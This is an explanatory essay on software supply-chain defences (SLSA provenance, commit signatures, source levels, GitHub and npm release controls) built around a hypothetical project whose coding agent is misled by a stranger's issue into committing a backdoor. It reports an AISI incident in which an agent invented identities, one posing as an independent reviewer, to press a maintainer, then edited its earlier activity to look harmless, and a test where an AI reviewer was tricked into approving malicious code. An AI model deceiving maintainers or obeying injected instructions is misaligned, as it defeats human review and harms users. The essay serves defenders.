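SLSA cites event-stream as an attack that checking the provenance of every dependency would have prevented, because the harmful package did not match its source code. This holds for the attack as it happened, but the attacker controlled flatmap-stream and could have committed the harmful code to its public repository and built the package from there. The package would then have had accurate provenance. Someone reading the repository might have found the code, but hardly anyone reads the source of a small dependency.

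SLSA counts an archive of source files as a built package, not as source code, so under SLSA, Tan's xz archive should have come with a record of how Tan made it from the repository. But Tan was a maintainer and could have committed the altered script or changed the build. SLSA doesn't claim to protect users from a producer who intends to publish malicious software, but says it can make such behaviour easier to discover by forcing it into public source code.

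The unauthorised Cline release shows how a missing provenance record can be useful. The program itself was unchanged, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380*, so it gave users no reason for suspicion. Likhith lists the missing record as a warning sign in its own right, but npm doesn't require provenance, so it still offered the release.

A missing record is suspicious only if the project normally provides one. SLSA describes a method called trust on first use, in which a user accepts a package's first version and compares each later record with the one before. Cline's release would have failed this comparison. Some legitimate releases would fail too. npm accepts provenance only from public repositories and cloud-hosted runners, so a project that makes its repository private or moves to its own build machines can no longer provide it. A maintainer who follows the OpenJS Foundation's advice and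 publishes a critical library by hand will not produce a record. Users who reject every package without a record would lose a lot of legitimate software.

At TanStack, the comparison would not have detected the attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, the US government's entry on the attack, confirms that npm accepted the packages through TanStack's legitimate trusted publisher and that the attacker did not modify the publishing workflow. The two failed runs were a better warning of the attack than the records were.

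### Rebuilding from the same source

A user who doesn't want to rely on a project's pipeline can use a rebuilder, an independent party that rebuilds the package from the same source code on its own machines. Some rebuilders offer their own copies for people to install. Rebuilders don't share the project's build cache, so a file planted in that cache would not reach them. SLSA presents using a rebuilder as one way users could have avoided the malicious TanStack packages.

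Rebuilders can also compare their results with the original. This works best when a build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs always produce the same file. If the official file then differs from a clean rebuild, something other than those inputs affected one of them. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have lacked the attacker's code. If foreign code altered Pocketdate during the build, a comparison could expose it even though every entry in the provenance record was correct.

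Users of the Go programming language usually download packages from a central service that prepares them from source. According to SLSA, people trust the service because others can independently reproduce its work, and a shared database of checksums (similar to digests) ensures that everyone receives the same file.

Linux distributions that built xz from Tan's archive reproduced the backdoor, so only a comparison with a build from the repository could have exposed it. Event-stream's harmful dependency would probably have failed such a comparison too.

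Rebuilding can't catch harmful code in the source. If a stranger's issue led Pocketdate's agent to commit a backdoor and Rafal merged it, every honest rebuilder would reproduce the backdoor. A matching rebuild might make users more confident in the bad release. Rebuilders that download the same compromised build tool could also produce matching compromised builds. SLSA warns that an attacker could compromise several rebuilders if they all run the same vulnerable software.

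Many packages are hard to compare. Some builds produce a slightly different file each time for harmless reasons, such as recording the build time, and someone then has to work out whether a difference matters. Companies with private source code would have to share it with the rebuilders or pay for several independent systems of their own. SLSA therefore accepts rebuilding as one way to meet its requirements but doesn't demand it.

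### What provenance was for

Defenders of provenance reply that it was never meant to certify that a package is safe. npm's *Generating provenance statements* tells maintainers that a package with provenance may still contain malicious code, and that the record links to source code and build instructions that developers can audit. SLSA separates evidence from policy, so provenance records how a package was built and somebody else has to decide whether that was good enough.

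When GitHub launched build provenance in 2023, it wrote that attackers seldom compromised a package's source code and more often used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version. It wanted to let users trace a package to public source code. An attacker who uploads a package from their own computer with stolen credentials can't produce a matching record, so provenance deals well with the attack GitHub described. The attackers who compromised TanStack and AsyncAPI instead used pipelines that produce valid records.

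In *Introducing npm package SLSA provenance support*, Martin-Jones wrote for Google's Open Source Insights team that users could check a package's build "to ensure that malicious parties have not created, tampered with or replaced" their code. Provenance can reveal that someone replaced a package after the build, but it can't show that nobody malicious created the code, and at SLSA level 2 it can't rule out tampering during the build. A user who read only this description could reasonably have expected more protection from TanStack's provenance records than they gave.

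A company could make the evidence more useful by refusing any version of Pocketdate that didn't come from release.yml on a GitHub-hosted runner, or whose commit wasn't on the main branch. It could also require source attestations and the results of security scans. These rules would block an upload with a stolen npm token and a release from an unmerged branch, but not harmful code that the agent wrote and Rafal approved, unless a scan recognised it.

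SLSA's specification says that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The registry is the best place to do this, because a check there protects everyone who installs the package. npm checks that a record is valid and consistent with the package, but it doesn't enforce the stricter policies that a company might choose. SLSA acknowledges that few organisations can check the records for all their dependencies. It suggests that a trusted verifier could examine the evidence once and publish a signed summary, which would save users work but give them another party to trust.

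The records are also useful after an attack. If a user found malware in Pocketdate 2.4.1, Ines and Rafal could use the digest to check whether the user had the official file, and the record to find the commit and workflow run that produced it. If the malware was in the commit, they could look at the pull request, the agent's session and the issue that started it. Otherwise, they would know to look for the cause in the build.

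## Who made a commit and how that can be checked

The build record for Pocketdate 2.4.1 identifies a commit, whose GitHub page shows a name, a picture and a date. Whoever made the commit could have chosen all three. Git, which stores a repository's history, accepts any name, email address and date, and GitHub uses the email address to find the picture and profile it displays.

ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, a security guide, examines a commit that seems to come from Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. It also seems to belong to GitHub's own repository for the step that fetches code in workflows. In fact an impostor made it in a fork. GitHub also shows a fork's commits under the original repository's address, so the address proves little.

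Forged names can mislead software too. SC Media reports that Manifold Security got an AI reviewer built on Claude to approve malicious code by putting a trusted developer's name on the commit. The test made this easy because its workflow automatically approved requests from "recognized industry legends", but a maintainer could plausibly write a similar rule for a colleague.

### Five records of authorship

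Ines and Rafal could consult five records to find out who made a change:

| Record | What it shows | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name, email and date | What someone entered when making the commit | Anyone who makes a commit |
| Account that pushed | Whose credential GitHub accepted | Anyone who has that credential |
| Cryptographic signature | That the holder of a key signed exactly these contents | Anyone who has the key, or can get a service to sign for them |
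| Co-author line | What someone wrote in the commit message | Anyone who writes the message |
| Agent's session log | What the agent received as instructions and what it did | Whoever controls the program or server that keeps the log |

GitHub itself records which account pushed a commit, so the account is better evidence than the author's name. A signature is even better evidence that nobody has changed the commit since it was signed. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit gets a "Verified" badge if its signature matches a key that GitHub recognises.

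By default, GitHub shows no warning on an unsigned commit, only a missing "Verified" badge, which is easy to overlook. Users can turn on "vigilant mode", which labels unsigned commits in their name "Unverified". If a thief signs a commit with a stolen key, the badge stays even after the owner cancels the key, because GitHub checks the signature only once. Commits can also lose the badge for harmless reasons, such as when a maintainer merges a pull request with GitHub's "rebase and merge" option, because GitHub rewrites the commits and can't sign them for their authors.

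The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that someone without the signing key can copy a signed commit so that the copy has a different ID but still shows as verified. The copy contains the same files, so this method can't be used to add harmful code. But the copy can get past a blocklist that identifies bad commits by ID, and it could confuse an investigator who expects a commit's contents to have only one ID.

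### Copilot's signature

In April 2026, GitHub began signing the commits that Copilot cloud agent makes. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, the badge on a signed commit shows that it "was genuinely made by the agent and hasn't been tampered with". Signing also lets Copilot work in repositories that accept only signed commits, which it could not do before.

This makes it hard to pass off someone else's commit as Copilot's, but no one can tell from the signature who prompted Copilot or what the prompt contained. If Rafal had given the leap-year issue to Copilot, the signature would have been equally valid whether the stranger's text described a real bug or contained a hidden request for a backdoor.

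The commit message is more helpful, because it credits the person who started the task as co-author and links to the session log. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) calls the link permanent. The signature covers the message, so changing either entry later would invalidate the signature. But the co-author didn't necessarily write the instructions. GitHub lets a user prompt Copilot in a session that another user started, and an issue's author may have written most of the original prompt. The place to look for those instructions is the log, which shows the tools Copilot used and its "internal monologue". Rafal could at least see there what Copilot did after reading the issue.

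### Commits in Claude's name

In early June 2026, the security company JFrog noticed that somebody had republished every npm package from one account within a short period. The new versions contained IronWorm, a self-spreading program that steals credentials from developers' computers. According to JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026), the researchers found the author details that the program uses for its commits and searched GitHub for them. The search returned fourteen results, all under the name "claude". The oldest was apparently 13 years old, from long before Claude existed.

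IronWorm had copied the date of each repository's latest genuine commit to make its own change look older than it was. JFrog counted 57 backdated commits across nine organisations. GitHub's workflow logs showed that the commits had arrived within the previous few days, from the account of a developer called ocrybit. JFrog concluded that IronWorm had stolen ocrybit's credentials, which meant that the logs had identified the right account but its owner was a victim.

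A larger attack followed on 4 August, when a descendant of Mini Shai-Hulud spread from the packages around keyv. In *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, Aguirre (2026) counted 1,381 malicious versions of 434 packages. The malware also used stolen GitHub tokens to commit startup settings like Miasma's to other repositories. These commits also carried Claude's name, but GitHub had signed them and marked them Verified.

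The attackers created the commits through an interface that GitHub offers to programs. GitHub signs commits made this way, so the attackers did not need to steal a signing key. The pkg.go.dev documentation for *commit-headless*, a tool that uses the same interface, confirms that GitHub signs these commits whatever type of token the program has. The signature proves that GitHub made the commit at the request of someone with a valid token. Aguirre warns against taking it as proof "that a human meant to" make the commit.

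It is less clear how Claude's name got onto commits that GitHub signed. GitHub's documentation says that bot commits are verified only if the request contains no custom author details. WorkOS, citing the security company Aikido, reports that the commits listed Claude as author and also had a line crediting Claude as co-author. The signature would cover that line without confirming that it was true. Aguirre's account of the badge is based on strings found in the malware and on how GitHub's interface behaves, so the signature is more certain than exactly how each commit looked.

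The three attacks left different evidence:

| Attack | Name on the commits | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Miasma, June 2026 | GitHub's own automation | None on the commits in Florescu's repositories |
| IronWorm, June 2026 | Claude | JFrog doesn't report one; the invented author and date make GitHub's signature unlikely |
| keyv and related packages, August 2026 | Claude | GitHub's, shown as Verified |

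Florescu treated the missing signature as proof that GitHub's automation had not made the Miasma commit. That reasoning would have failed in August. A rule that accepts only signed commits would have blocked Miasma's commits, but not commits that GitHub itself had signed.

The disguise predates both June attacks. On 12 May, the day after the attack on TanStack, someone published what appeared to be the full source code of Shai-Hulud on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) found that the code already put Claude's name on commits and created them through GitHub's interface. Copies spread before GitHub removed the code, so other attackers could reuse the method.

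### Why an agent's name is good cover

JFrog thinks IronWorm matched the names on its commits to the changes it made. IronWorm used Claude's name when it altered how a package was built, because people expect a coding assistant to make such edits. It could also replace a workflow under the name of an update bot such as Dependabot, though JFrog never saw it do so.

Claude Code now produces so many public pull requests that a commit falsely attributed to Claude attracts little attention. Aguirre suspects that many developers stopped reading agents' commits closely months ago.

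A commit is also harder to ask about when it has an agent's name on it. If Rafal found an odd commit in Ines's name, he could ask her whether she had made it, but if it was in Claude's name, he might assume it came from one of her sessions and never mention it.

The August malware skipped branches that belonged to Copilot and Dependabot. Datadog Security Labs, which found the same rule in the May source code, thinks the attackers wanted to avoid interfering with automated systems. Aguirre thinks they wanted their commits on branches that people merge, since bots' branches are often temporary. The rule would serve both purposes.

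A false name can also help defenders. Elastic advises looking for Claude's name together with the August malware's standard commit message. JFrog recommends checking for commits by any automated identity outside its usual setting. That check would work well at Pocketdate, where the agent has its own account and a commit by "claude" would be out of place. A team that uses Claude Code every day would have many more commits to sort through.

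### SLSA's source track

Signatures and logs concern individual commits. A user of Pocketdate would also want to know whether the project followed its own rules when it accepted the change. SLSA's build levels don't cover this, so version 1.2 of the specification, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, added a separate set of levels for source code. SLSA's *Source* defines four:

- **Level 1:** the project uses a version control system, such as Git.
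- **Level 2:** the code host preserves the history of each branch and issues a signed record of how each new version of the code came about.
- **Level 3:** the host also enforces the project's own rules, such as required tests, and records that it did so.
- **Level 4:** two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch.

The signed record, or source attestation, covers when a change happened, who made it and which rules were in force. It can also cover how a tag came to point at a commit. For Pocketdate, this would add the account that pushed the tag, which is missing from npm's build record. Under SLSA, each code host chooses the format of the detailed record, because GitHub and its competitors work differently. The host also issues a short summary with the level that a commit meets, to make checking easier. The specification's list of levels for this summary stops at 3,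 presumably by mistake.

The host has to create these records as changes happen, and a rule counts only while it is continuously in force. Suppose an agent on Ines's laptop used her administrator login to turn off the review rule, pushed a commit and turned the rule back on. A user looking at the branch today would see nothing wrong. Under SLSA, continuous enforcement would have to start again from a later commit, and the commit pushed while the rule was off wouldn't count as protected.

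Level 4 applies to protected branches, so it wouldn't stop Pocketdate's agent from tagging an unreviewed commit outside them. But that commit wouldn't qualify for level 4, and a registry or user that required it could reject the release. For this reason, SLSA recommends checking source attestations together with build provenance. When both are checked, an attacker who gets into the repository has to satisfy the review rules as well as the build requirements.

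In April 2025, SLSA (2025) described two-party review as controversial within its own community, which had earlier postponed the requirement. Small projects find it difficult to meet. For years, for example, Lasse Collin would have had no one else at xz to review his changes.

### When the author or reviewer is an agent

SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. For level 4, either the author and the reviewer must be two different trusted people, or two trusted people must both review the change. An agent is not a person under this definition, whatever permissions it has. Applied to Pocketdate, the rule gives these results:

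| Author | Approval | Does the change meet level 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | Rafal | Yes |
| The project's agent, from its own account | Rafal | No; Ines would have to approve it too |
| The project's agent, from its own account | Copilot code review | No, unless the project grants an exception |
| An agent using Rafal's login | Ines | It appears to, but Ines may be the only person who read it |
| An agent using Rafal's login | Another agent using Ines's login | It appears to, but perhaps nobody read it |

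The leap-year fix is in the second row, so it would not meet level 4 even though Rafal read and approved every line. Similarly, GitHub does not count a person's approval of work they asked Copilot to do.

The last two rows show a weakness in the evidence. Read strictly, the definition excludes an agent that uses a person's login. But a code host authenticates accounts, and it cannot directly determine whether Rafal or his agent clicked the button. A project could therefore look safer if it gave its agent a maintainer's login than if it gave the agent its own account.

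Two accounts may also belong to one party. In the July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a single agent created several identities to press a maintainer to accept its code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that one of them posed as an independent reviewer. The invented reviewer would not have counted under SLSA, because the project had never authorised it. The two-party rule gives less protection if one person controls two accounts that the project trusts.

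SLSA also lets a project permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from its rules, for instance by allowing a bot to merge changes without review by two people. The exemption is part of the level 4 requirements, so a project could apparently use it and still claim that level. SLSA's examples of trusted robots are Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories.

Whether a coding agent qualifies for the exemption is debatable. The definition requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's "identity and codebase". Ines and Rafal might be able to show this for the agent's software. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt and on whatever it reads, which the definition doesn't cover. A single stranger can influence that behaviour by opening an issue. SLSA suggests that people assessing a code host ask how it controls robots' contributions, for example by requiring that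 a robot be built from well-reviewed source at a high build level. That would be good evidence of where the robot came from, but not of who was directing it. A cautious reading would reserve the exemption for bots that make one narrow kind of change and don't take instructions from text.

### Recording the model, prompt and person

Several projects are trying to record what SLSA leaves out. One of them, Git AI (2026), keeps notes on how AI contributed to code. Since May, it has linked each prompt to its session, so that someone can reconstruct a long piece of work in order. It also saves the transcript while the agent works instead of at the end.

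Other developers have proposed that the program running an agent should sign a receipt for each action, using a key that the agent can't reach. Another suggestion is for projects to publish a machine-readable statement of how much they use agents and under what rules. SLSA would allow a project to add its own entries to a source summary, such as one stating that a person had read every change by an agent. But each project decides what its entries mean, so users couldn't easily compare them across projects.

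A simpler method is to add a line to the commit message. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* recommends "Assisted-by", which discloses the AI's help but leaves a person as the author. It also suggests having Git add the line automatically. Fedora, a Linux distribution, uses a similar line and holds the contributor fully accountable.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the most detailed policies on AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and came into effect with Linux 7.0. Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, a legal statement rather than a cryptographic signature, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids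 agents from adding this line because only humans can make that commitment. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. When an assistant finds and fixes a bug, it "must never send anything itself".

The policy originally called for contributors to name the agent and the model version. In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing both with "LLM" (large language model). Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted the change for discussion. Brauner argued that the names gave companies "free advertising" and gave maintainers little information. At least one maintainer was already removing the attribution lines before accepting patches. Another developer suggested recording what the AI had been used for, such as design or tests, and a separate patch would have deleted the attribution rule. Brauner's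 wording is now in the kernel's documentation.

The kernel project therefore records less about the model than it did at first. This suits the record's purpose, which is to make sure that a person answers for each patch. But it would be less useful to an investigator who learned that one version of a model was easy to mislead and wanted to find every change that version had made.

### Objections to fuller records

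Prompts and transcripts can contain private information. Rafal might paste in an error message with a customer's name, or an agent on his laptop might read a file from his employer. SLSA requires that anyone who can access a version of the code can also access its detailed source record. If Pocketdate put its prompts in that record, anyone could read them. A project could publish only a digest of the transcript and keep the text private. An investigator could later check that nobody had altered the transcript, but users would learn nothing about its contents from the digest.

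Volume is another problem, because agents now draft a large share of GitHub's pull requests and a session log can be far longer than the change it explains. Aguirre calls the advice that developers read their agents' commits "true and useless at scale". This objection is stronger against reading every log than against keeping logs, because after an attack Ines and Rafal would need to find only the few sessions behind the bad release.

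The most serious objection is that the party under suspicion often writes the record. IronWorm added an agent's name to commits that no agent had made, and a dishonest contributor can just as easily leave one out. During the AISI incident, after someone publicly challenged the agent's pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A disclosure line helps honest contributors be clear with each other, but it can't expose someone who intends to deceive.

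It therefore matters who keeps the log. GitHub stores Copilot's session logs on its own servers, so malware on Rafal's laptop would have difficulty rewriting them. If a local agent saves its transcript on the laptop, anyone who controls the machine could change it before anybody else saw it. Signed receipts would make later changes easier to detect, unless the attacker also controlled the program that signs them.

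## Approvals, limits and delays before a release reaches users

Signed commits and session logs would help Ines and Rafal investigate a bad release, but only after users had installed it. Other controls can stop or delay a release. Many apply only to outsiders, and Pocketdate's agent is an insider because it has write access.

### Closing gaps in the review rule

The review rule on Pocketdate's main branch restricts the agent, but the agent can still approve any pull request except its own. If Ines opened a pull request and the agent pushed another commit to it, the agent could approve the whole change, including its own commit. The software company ConSol recommends two settings that would prevent this. One requires approval from someone other than the last person to push, and the other cancels existing approvals when new commits arrive.

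Houwing (2026) explains in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub's early defaults let a workflow approve a pull request, and its approval counted towards the number required. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left such approvals switched on so that existing workflows would keep working. ConSol advises maintainers to switch them off. Otherwise an agent running in a workflow might be able to approve changes with the job's token.

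Older projects may also give their jobs broader permissions than they need. In February 2023 GitHub made the job's token read-only by default, but only for new organisations and repositories. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns that someone who misuses a token with write permission could change the repository's contents and create or alter releases.

Pocketdate's agent has its own credential, and Ines can restrict that as well. With an access token that lacks GitHub's separate permission for workflow files, the agent could push the leap-year fix but not an edit to release.yml.

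### Choosing who can start a release

By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can start its workflows. Administrators can change this with policies GitHub introduced in June. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* explains that a rule can name people, roles or apps. According to GitHub's announcement (2026), an administrator could therefore give a contributor write access "without granting them the ability to execute workflows".

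At first a policy covered a whole repository. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that since 17 September a policy can cover a single workflow file. Ines could therefore let only herself and Rafal start release.yml, while the agent's pushes would still run the tests. If the agent pushed a version tag, GitHub would refuse to start the release. The agent couldn't publish by copying the workflow to a new file either, because PyPI accepts uploads only from release.yml.

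For Pocketdate, this is probably the most useful of GitHub's 2026 changes to workflows. However, it is optional, and it only checks which account is acting, so it would not stop an agent that used Rafal's login.

Projects that run an agent inside a workflow can also separate it from the job that makes changes. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents this way, became generally available on 28 October. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the agent's job has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make the changes. A misled agent then has no token to push with, though it might still request a harmful change through the job that can write. The protection doesn't cover custom jobs or an agent that has direct write permission, so it depends on how each project sets up its workflow.

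### Approval before the upload

An environment with required reviewers adds a check even when a maintainer starts the release. GitHub lets administrators name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one approval is enough. Reviewers need only read access, so Ines could ask an experienced user to review releases without letting that person change the code.

A reviewer can normally approve a run they started. Since October 2023, administrators have been able to forbid this, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023). The ban is useful when an agent uses someone's login. If an agent on Rafal's laptop pushed a tag as Rafal, GitHub would treat Rafal as having started the run and wait for Ines to approve it. But by default, administrators can bypass an environment's rules, and Rafal is an administrator. Ines could turn the bypass off, but an agent with Rafal's login could turn it back on.

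Public repositories can use required reviewers on any current plan. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* restricts them in private repositories to the Enterprise plan.

A GitHub environment protects only releases that go through it. Houwing describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer vision library, in which attackers published four versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The project's own release workflow built the first two from a tampered cache. The attackers uploaded the other two with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Required reviewers on GitHub could not have stopped those two uploads, which never passed through GitHub.

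### Staged publishing at npm

npm can ask for approval after the upload instead. On 22 May 2026 it introduced staged publishing, in which a release waits at the registry until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. For the JavaScript edition of Pocketdate, a release would go like this:

1. Someone pushes a version tag, and release.yml builds the package as before.
2. The upload job sends the package to npm's staging area. This needs no second factor, so the job can run with nobody present.
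3. npm runs automated checks and lists the version as staged. Ines and Rafal can see who submitted it, download it and look inside, but users can't install it.
4. Ines or Rafal approves or rejects it, on npm's website or from the command line. To approve it, they have to supply a second factor.
5. npm publishes the approved version.

Any maintainer with publishing rights can approve a release, including the one who started it. Staged publishing therefore ensures that at least one person takes part, but it doesn't require a second.

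The maintainers would also need to change the trusted publisher's settings to allow only staging. npm then rejects any direct release from that workflow, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). Without this limit, someone who edited release.yml could make it publish directly. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) notes that staging works with any type of token, so projects that still use tokens can stage releases too.

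Staged publishing depends on the agent being unable to supply the second factor. A physical security key that Rafal has to touch meets this condition well. If he kept his second factor in a password manager on the laptop where his agent runs, an agent that could control the screen might be able to use that factor. Rafal could also mistake a release the agent had started for one Ines had started, and approve it.

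The other assumption is that the person who approves the package looks at it. A quick look would probably have caught the malware at TanStack and OpenAPI React Query Codegen, where it made the packages conspicuously larger. GHAPPIER's single added line would have been much easier to miss. If Rafal had already merged harmful code from the agent, the staged package would match the source he had approved.

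npm is gradually introducing batches, which let a maintainer approve up to 100 staged versions with one second-factor check. A batch can include only one version of each package. The TanStack attacker published two versions of each of 42 packages, so a maintainer who approved batches without looking could have released all 84 with two checks. Batches would save a lot of time for a project like TanStack, which has 295 packages, but few people would open dozens of packages before clicking once.

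Maven Central, the main registry for Java, lets publishers choose whether an upload goes live automatically or waits for someone to release it. PEP 694, a 2022 proposal for Python, describes staged uploads, partly so that maintainers can test a release before publishing it. PyPI advises maintainers to use a GitHub environment with reviewers. Reviewers approve a release through their GitHub login, without a fresh second factor, so an agent with a maintainer's credentials can more easily give that approval.

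### GitHub's changes from March to July 2026

Staged publishing was one of several changes that GitHub made to npm and its workflow system in response to supply-chain attacks. Some took effect automatically, while others need a maintainer to turn them on:

| Change | Default or optional? | Does it restrict Pocketdate's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing (May) | Optional | Yes, if the agent can't supply the second factor |
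| Policies on who and what may start workflows (June) | Optional | Yes, if a rule excludes the agent |
| Safer fetching of code in workflows (June) | Default, with exceptions for some versions | No; it blocks code from outsiders' forks |
| Read-only cache for events that outsiders can cause (June) | Default | No; workflows started by a push can still write to the cache |
| 72-hour freeze on high-impact npm accounts after a change of email address or use of a recovery code (June) | Default | No; the agent has no npm account |
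| Holding suspicious workflow runs (July) | Default in public repositories | Only if GitHub finds the run suspicious |
| Firewall for workflows | Technical preview | No; it records network traffic but doesn't block it yet |

Only two changes in the table reliably restrict an agent with write access, and both are optional. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* takes a similar view of the changes as a whole, describing the automatic ones as moderate and the strongest as still opt-in.

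Even the defaults don't cover every project. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) explains that workflows naming only a supported major version of the fetching step received the safer version automatically. Projects that had pinned the step to an exact version have to update it themselves. Pinning is otherwise good practice, and TanStack adopted it after its attack, so some of the more careful projects may still be using the old behaviour. Maintainers can also opt out of the defaults, for example by restoring a workflow's write access to the cache, although GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* warns that this brings back the risk of tampering.

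On 28 July, GitHub (2026) announced a hold on suspicious runs in response to attackers who use stolen credentials to push malicious workflows. GitHub pauses the run until someone with write access approves it in a logged-in web session. Pocketdate's agent has write access, but it uses a token, so it couldn't approve the run. TechRepublic notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed what makes a run look suspicious or how often it expects that judgment to be wrong. If the agent pushed a version tag and started an unaltered release.yml, the run would look much like any other release.

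GitHub introduced its block on the pull_request_target event more slowly, because many projects depend on it. It postponed the block by a month, to 2 December. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) also announced two trial periods of two hours each in November, so that maintainers could find out which workflows would fail. Projects can still allow the event for particular workflows.

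### Waiting before installing a release

Users can protect themselves from a bad release by waiting before they install it. Dependabot's three-day wait does this for the updates it proposes. In October, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of a package firewall, which sits between a registry and the machines that download from it, including those where coding agents work. Administrators can set their own waiting period. The firewall can also check whether a release lacks the provenance that earlier versions had, which was the case with Cline's unauthorised release. It is available only to companies on GitHub's enterprise cloud plan, and they have to configure each machine to use it.

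How long a wait needs to be depends on how quickly somebody notices the attack. Six of the attacks on published packages give an idea:

| Attack | Time from harmful release to discovery or removal | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 14 minutes to detection, about 8 hours to a warning on npm | Yes |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen | 18 minutes to a public report, about 3 hours to removal | Yes |
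| TanStack | About 30 minutes to a public report | Yes |
| Nx | 4 hours to removal | Yes |
| xz | 34 days to a public report | No |
| event-stream | 52 days to removal | No |

For these six attacks, waiting 30 days would have been no better than waiting three. One day would probably have been enough for the first four, but three days allows for weekends and for registries that are slow to remove a package. A three-day wait would also have kept TanStack's malicious code off Grafana's build machines.

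The table includes only attacks that somebody found, so it may make detection look faster than it is. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes attackers who had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. No practical waiting period would protect users from a package that goes unnoticed for years.

If every user delayed installing new releases, someone else would have to catch the bad ones during the delay. Security companies scan new packages whether or not anyone has installed them, and they quickly flagged the bad Cline and TanStack releases. But people discovered the xz and event-stream attacks by chance, while running the new versions. If all users had waited, those attacks might only have been discovered later.

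A waiting period also delays good releases. Pocketdate users would get the leap-year fix three days late, and a delayed security fix could leave them exposed to a known flaw.

npm 12 blocks installation scripts, which gives some protection to people who install a release immediately. Rojas (2026) notes in *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines* that npm had run such scripts for more than fifteen years, and the change may break projects that rely on them without knowing it. The block also doesn't stop malicious packages that avoid these scripts, such as one with millions of recorded downloads described in The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026).

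Alerts can help maintainers discover a problem sooner. GitHub's governance guide for enterprises suggests alerts for changes to workflow files and for attempts to bypass a repository's rules. At Pocketdate, a simpler option would be to message both maintainers whenever a new version appears. If neither of them expected the release, they could start investigating as soon as one of them saw the message.

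### The dispute over delays and signing

GitHub's changes started an argument on the discussion forum Hacker News. According to InfoQ, commenters disagreed less about the individual controls than about whether delays were the right approach at all.

One commenter thought the 72-hour account freeze was far too short and preferred 30 days, because a maintainer may be ill or travelling and attackers often choose a Friday. Others replied that a month without publishing would require a way to make urgent exceptions. A third suggestion was to measure how long maintainers take to respond to a compromise and set the freeze just longer than most of them need.

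A commenter called lrvick objected more fundamentally. They said they had once bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. They could then have reset the author's password and sent code to roughly 70,000 companies. A freeze wouldn't have helped, presumably because the author was no longer there to notice it. lrvick wanted npm to support author-side signing, in which maintainers sign each package with their own key. Linux distributions have done this since the 1990s, but npm has declined for a decade to add it.

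In reply, another commenter argued that Linux distributions are instead safer because fewer people can publish updates and because the updates take time to reach users. The commenter added that a build system controlled by attackers will sign their packages too. Supporters of delays also pointed out that a waiting period works even when attackers disguise their code in new ways, and gives scanners time to catch up.

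lrvick's example is a good argument for signing. Someone who bought the domain would not have had the author's key, and users' tools could have rejected the package. But authors lose keys, so npm would need a way to replace them, and an attacker could try to abuse that process just as lrvick could have abused the password reset. The objection about build systems is weaker if the author keeps the key on a separate device. The author would then be signing a file that the pipeline had built, however, and would have to inspect it first. Signing also gives no protection from a dishonest maintainer like Jia Tan.

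For Pocketdate, the benefit of signing would depend on where Ines and Rafal kept their keys. If an agent could use a key on Rafal's laptop, it could sign its own releases. A hardware key that Rafal had to touch would work much like the second factor in staged publishing. The main difference is that users can verify a signature themselves without trusting npm, though they need tools that do it. With staged publishing, npm enforces the approval for everyone, but users have to trust npm.

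InfoQ reports that npm declined because it thought signing would put off contributors. Staged publishing also means extra work for maintainers, but only for those who choose to use it.

### How well people review changes

The value of an approval depends on how much attention the reviewer pays, and experiments on security review suggest that people miss a lot. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues found that reviewers were much more likely to notice a vulnerability when asked to focus on security.

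These experiments don't measure how well people review the work of today's coding agents. There are many more pull requests from agents, and they tend to change more files, which probably makes each one harder to review. But the student who looked at an agent's pull request to myNetwork recognised the malware in it.

The second of these experiments suggests an improvement that takes little effort. When Rafal reviews the agent's leap-year fix, he is likely to check whether it handles dates correctly. He could then read it again, checking only whether any line does something a date library shouldn't, such as contacting a server. A second reading would not have helped at TanStack, where the merged changes were harmless.

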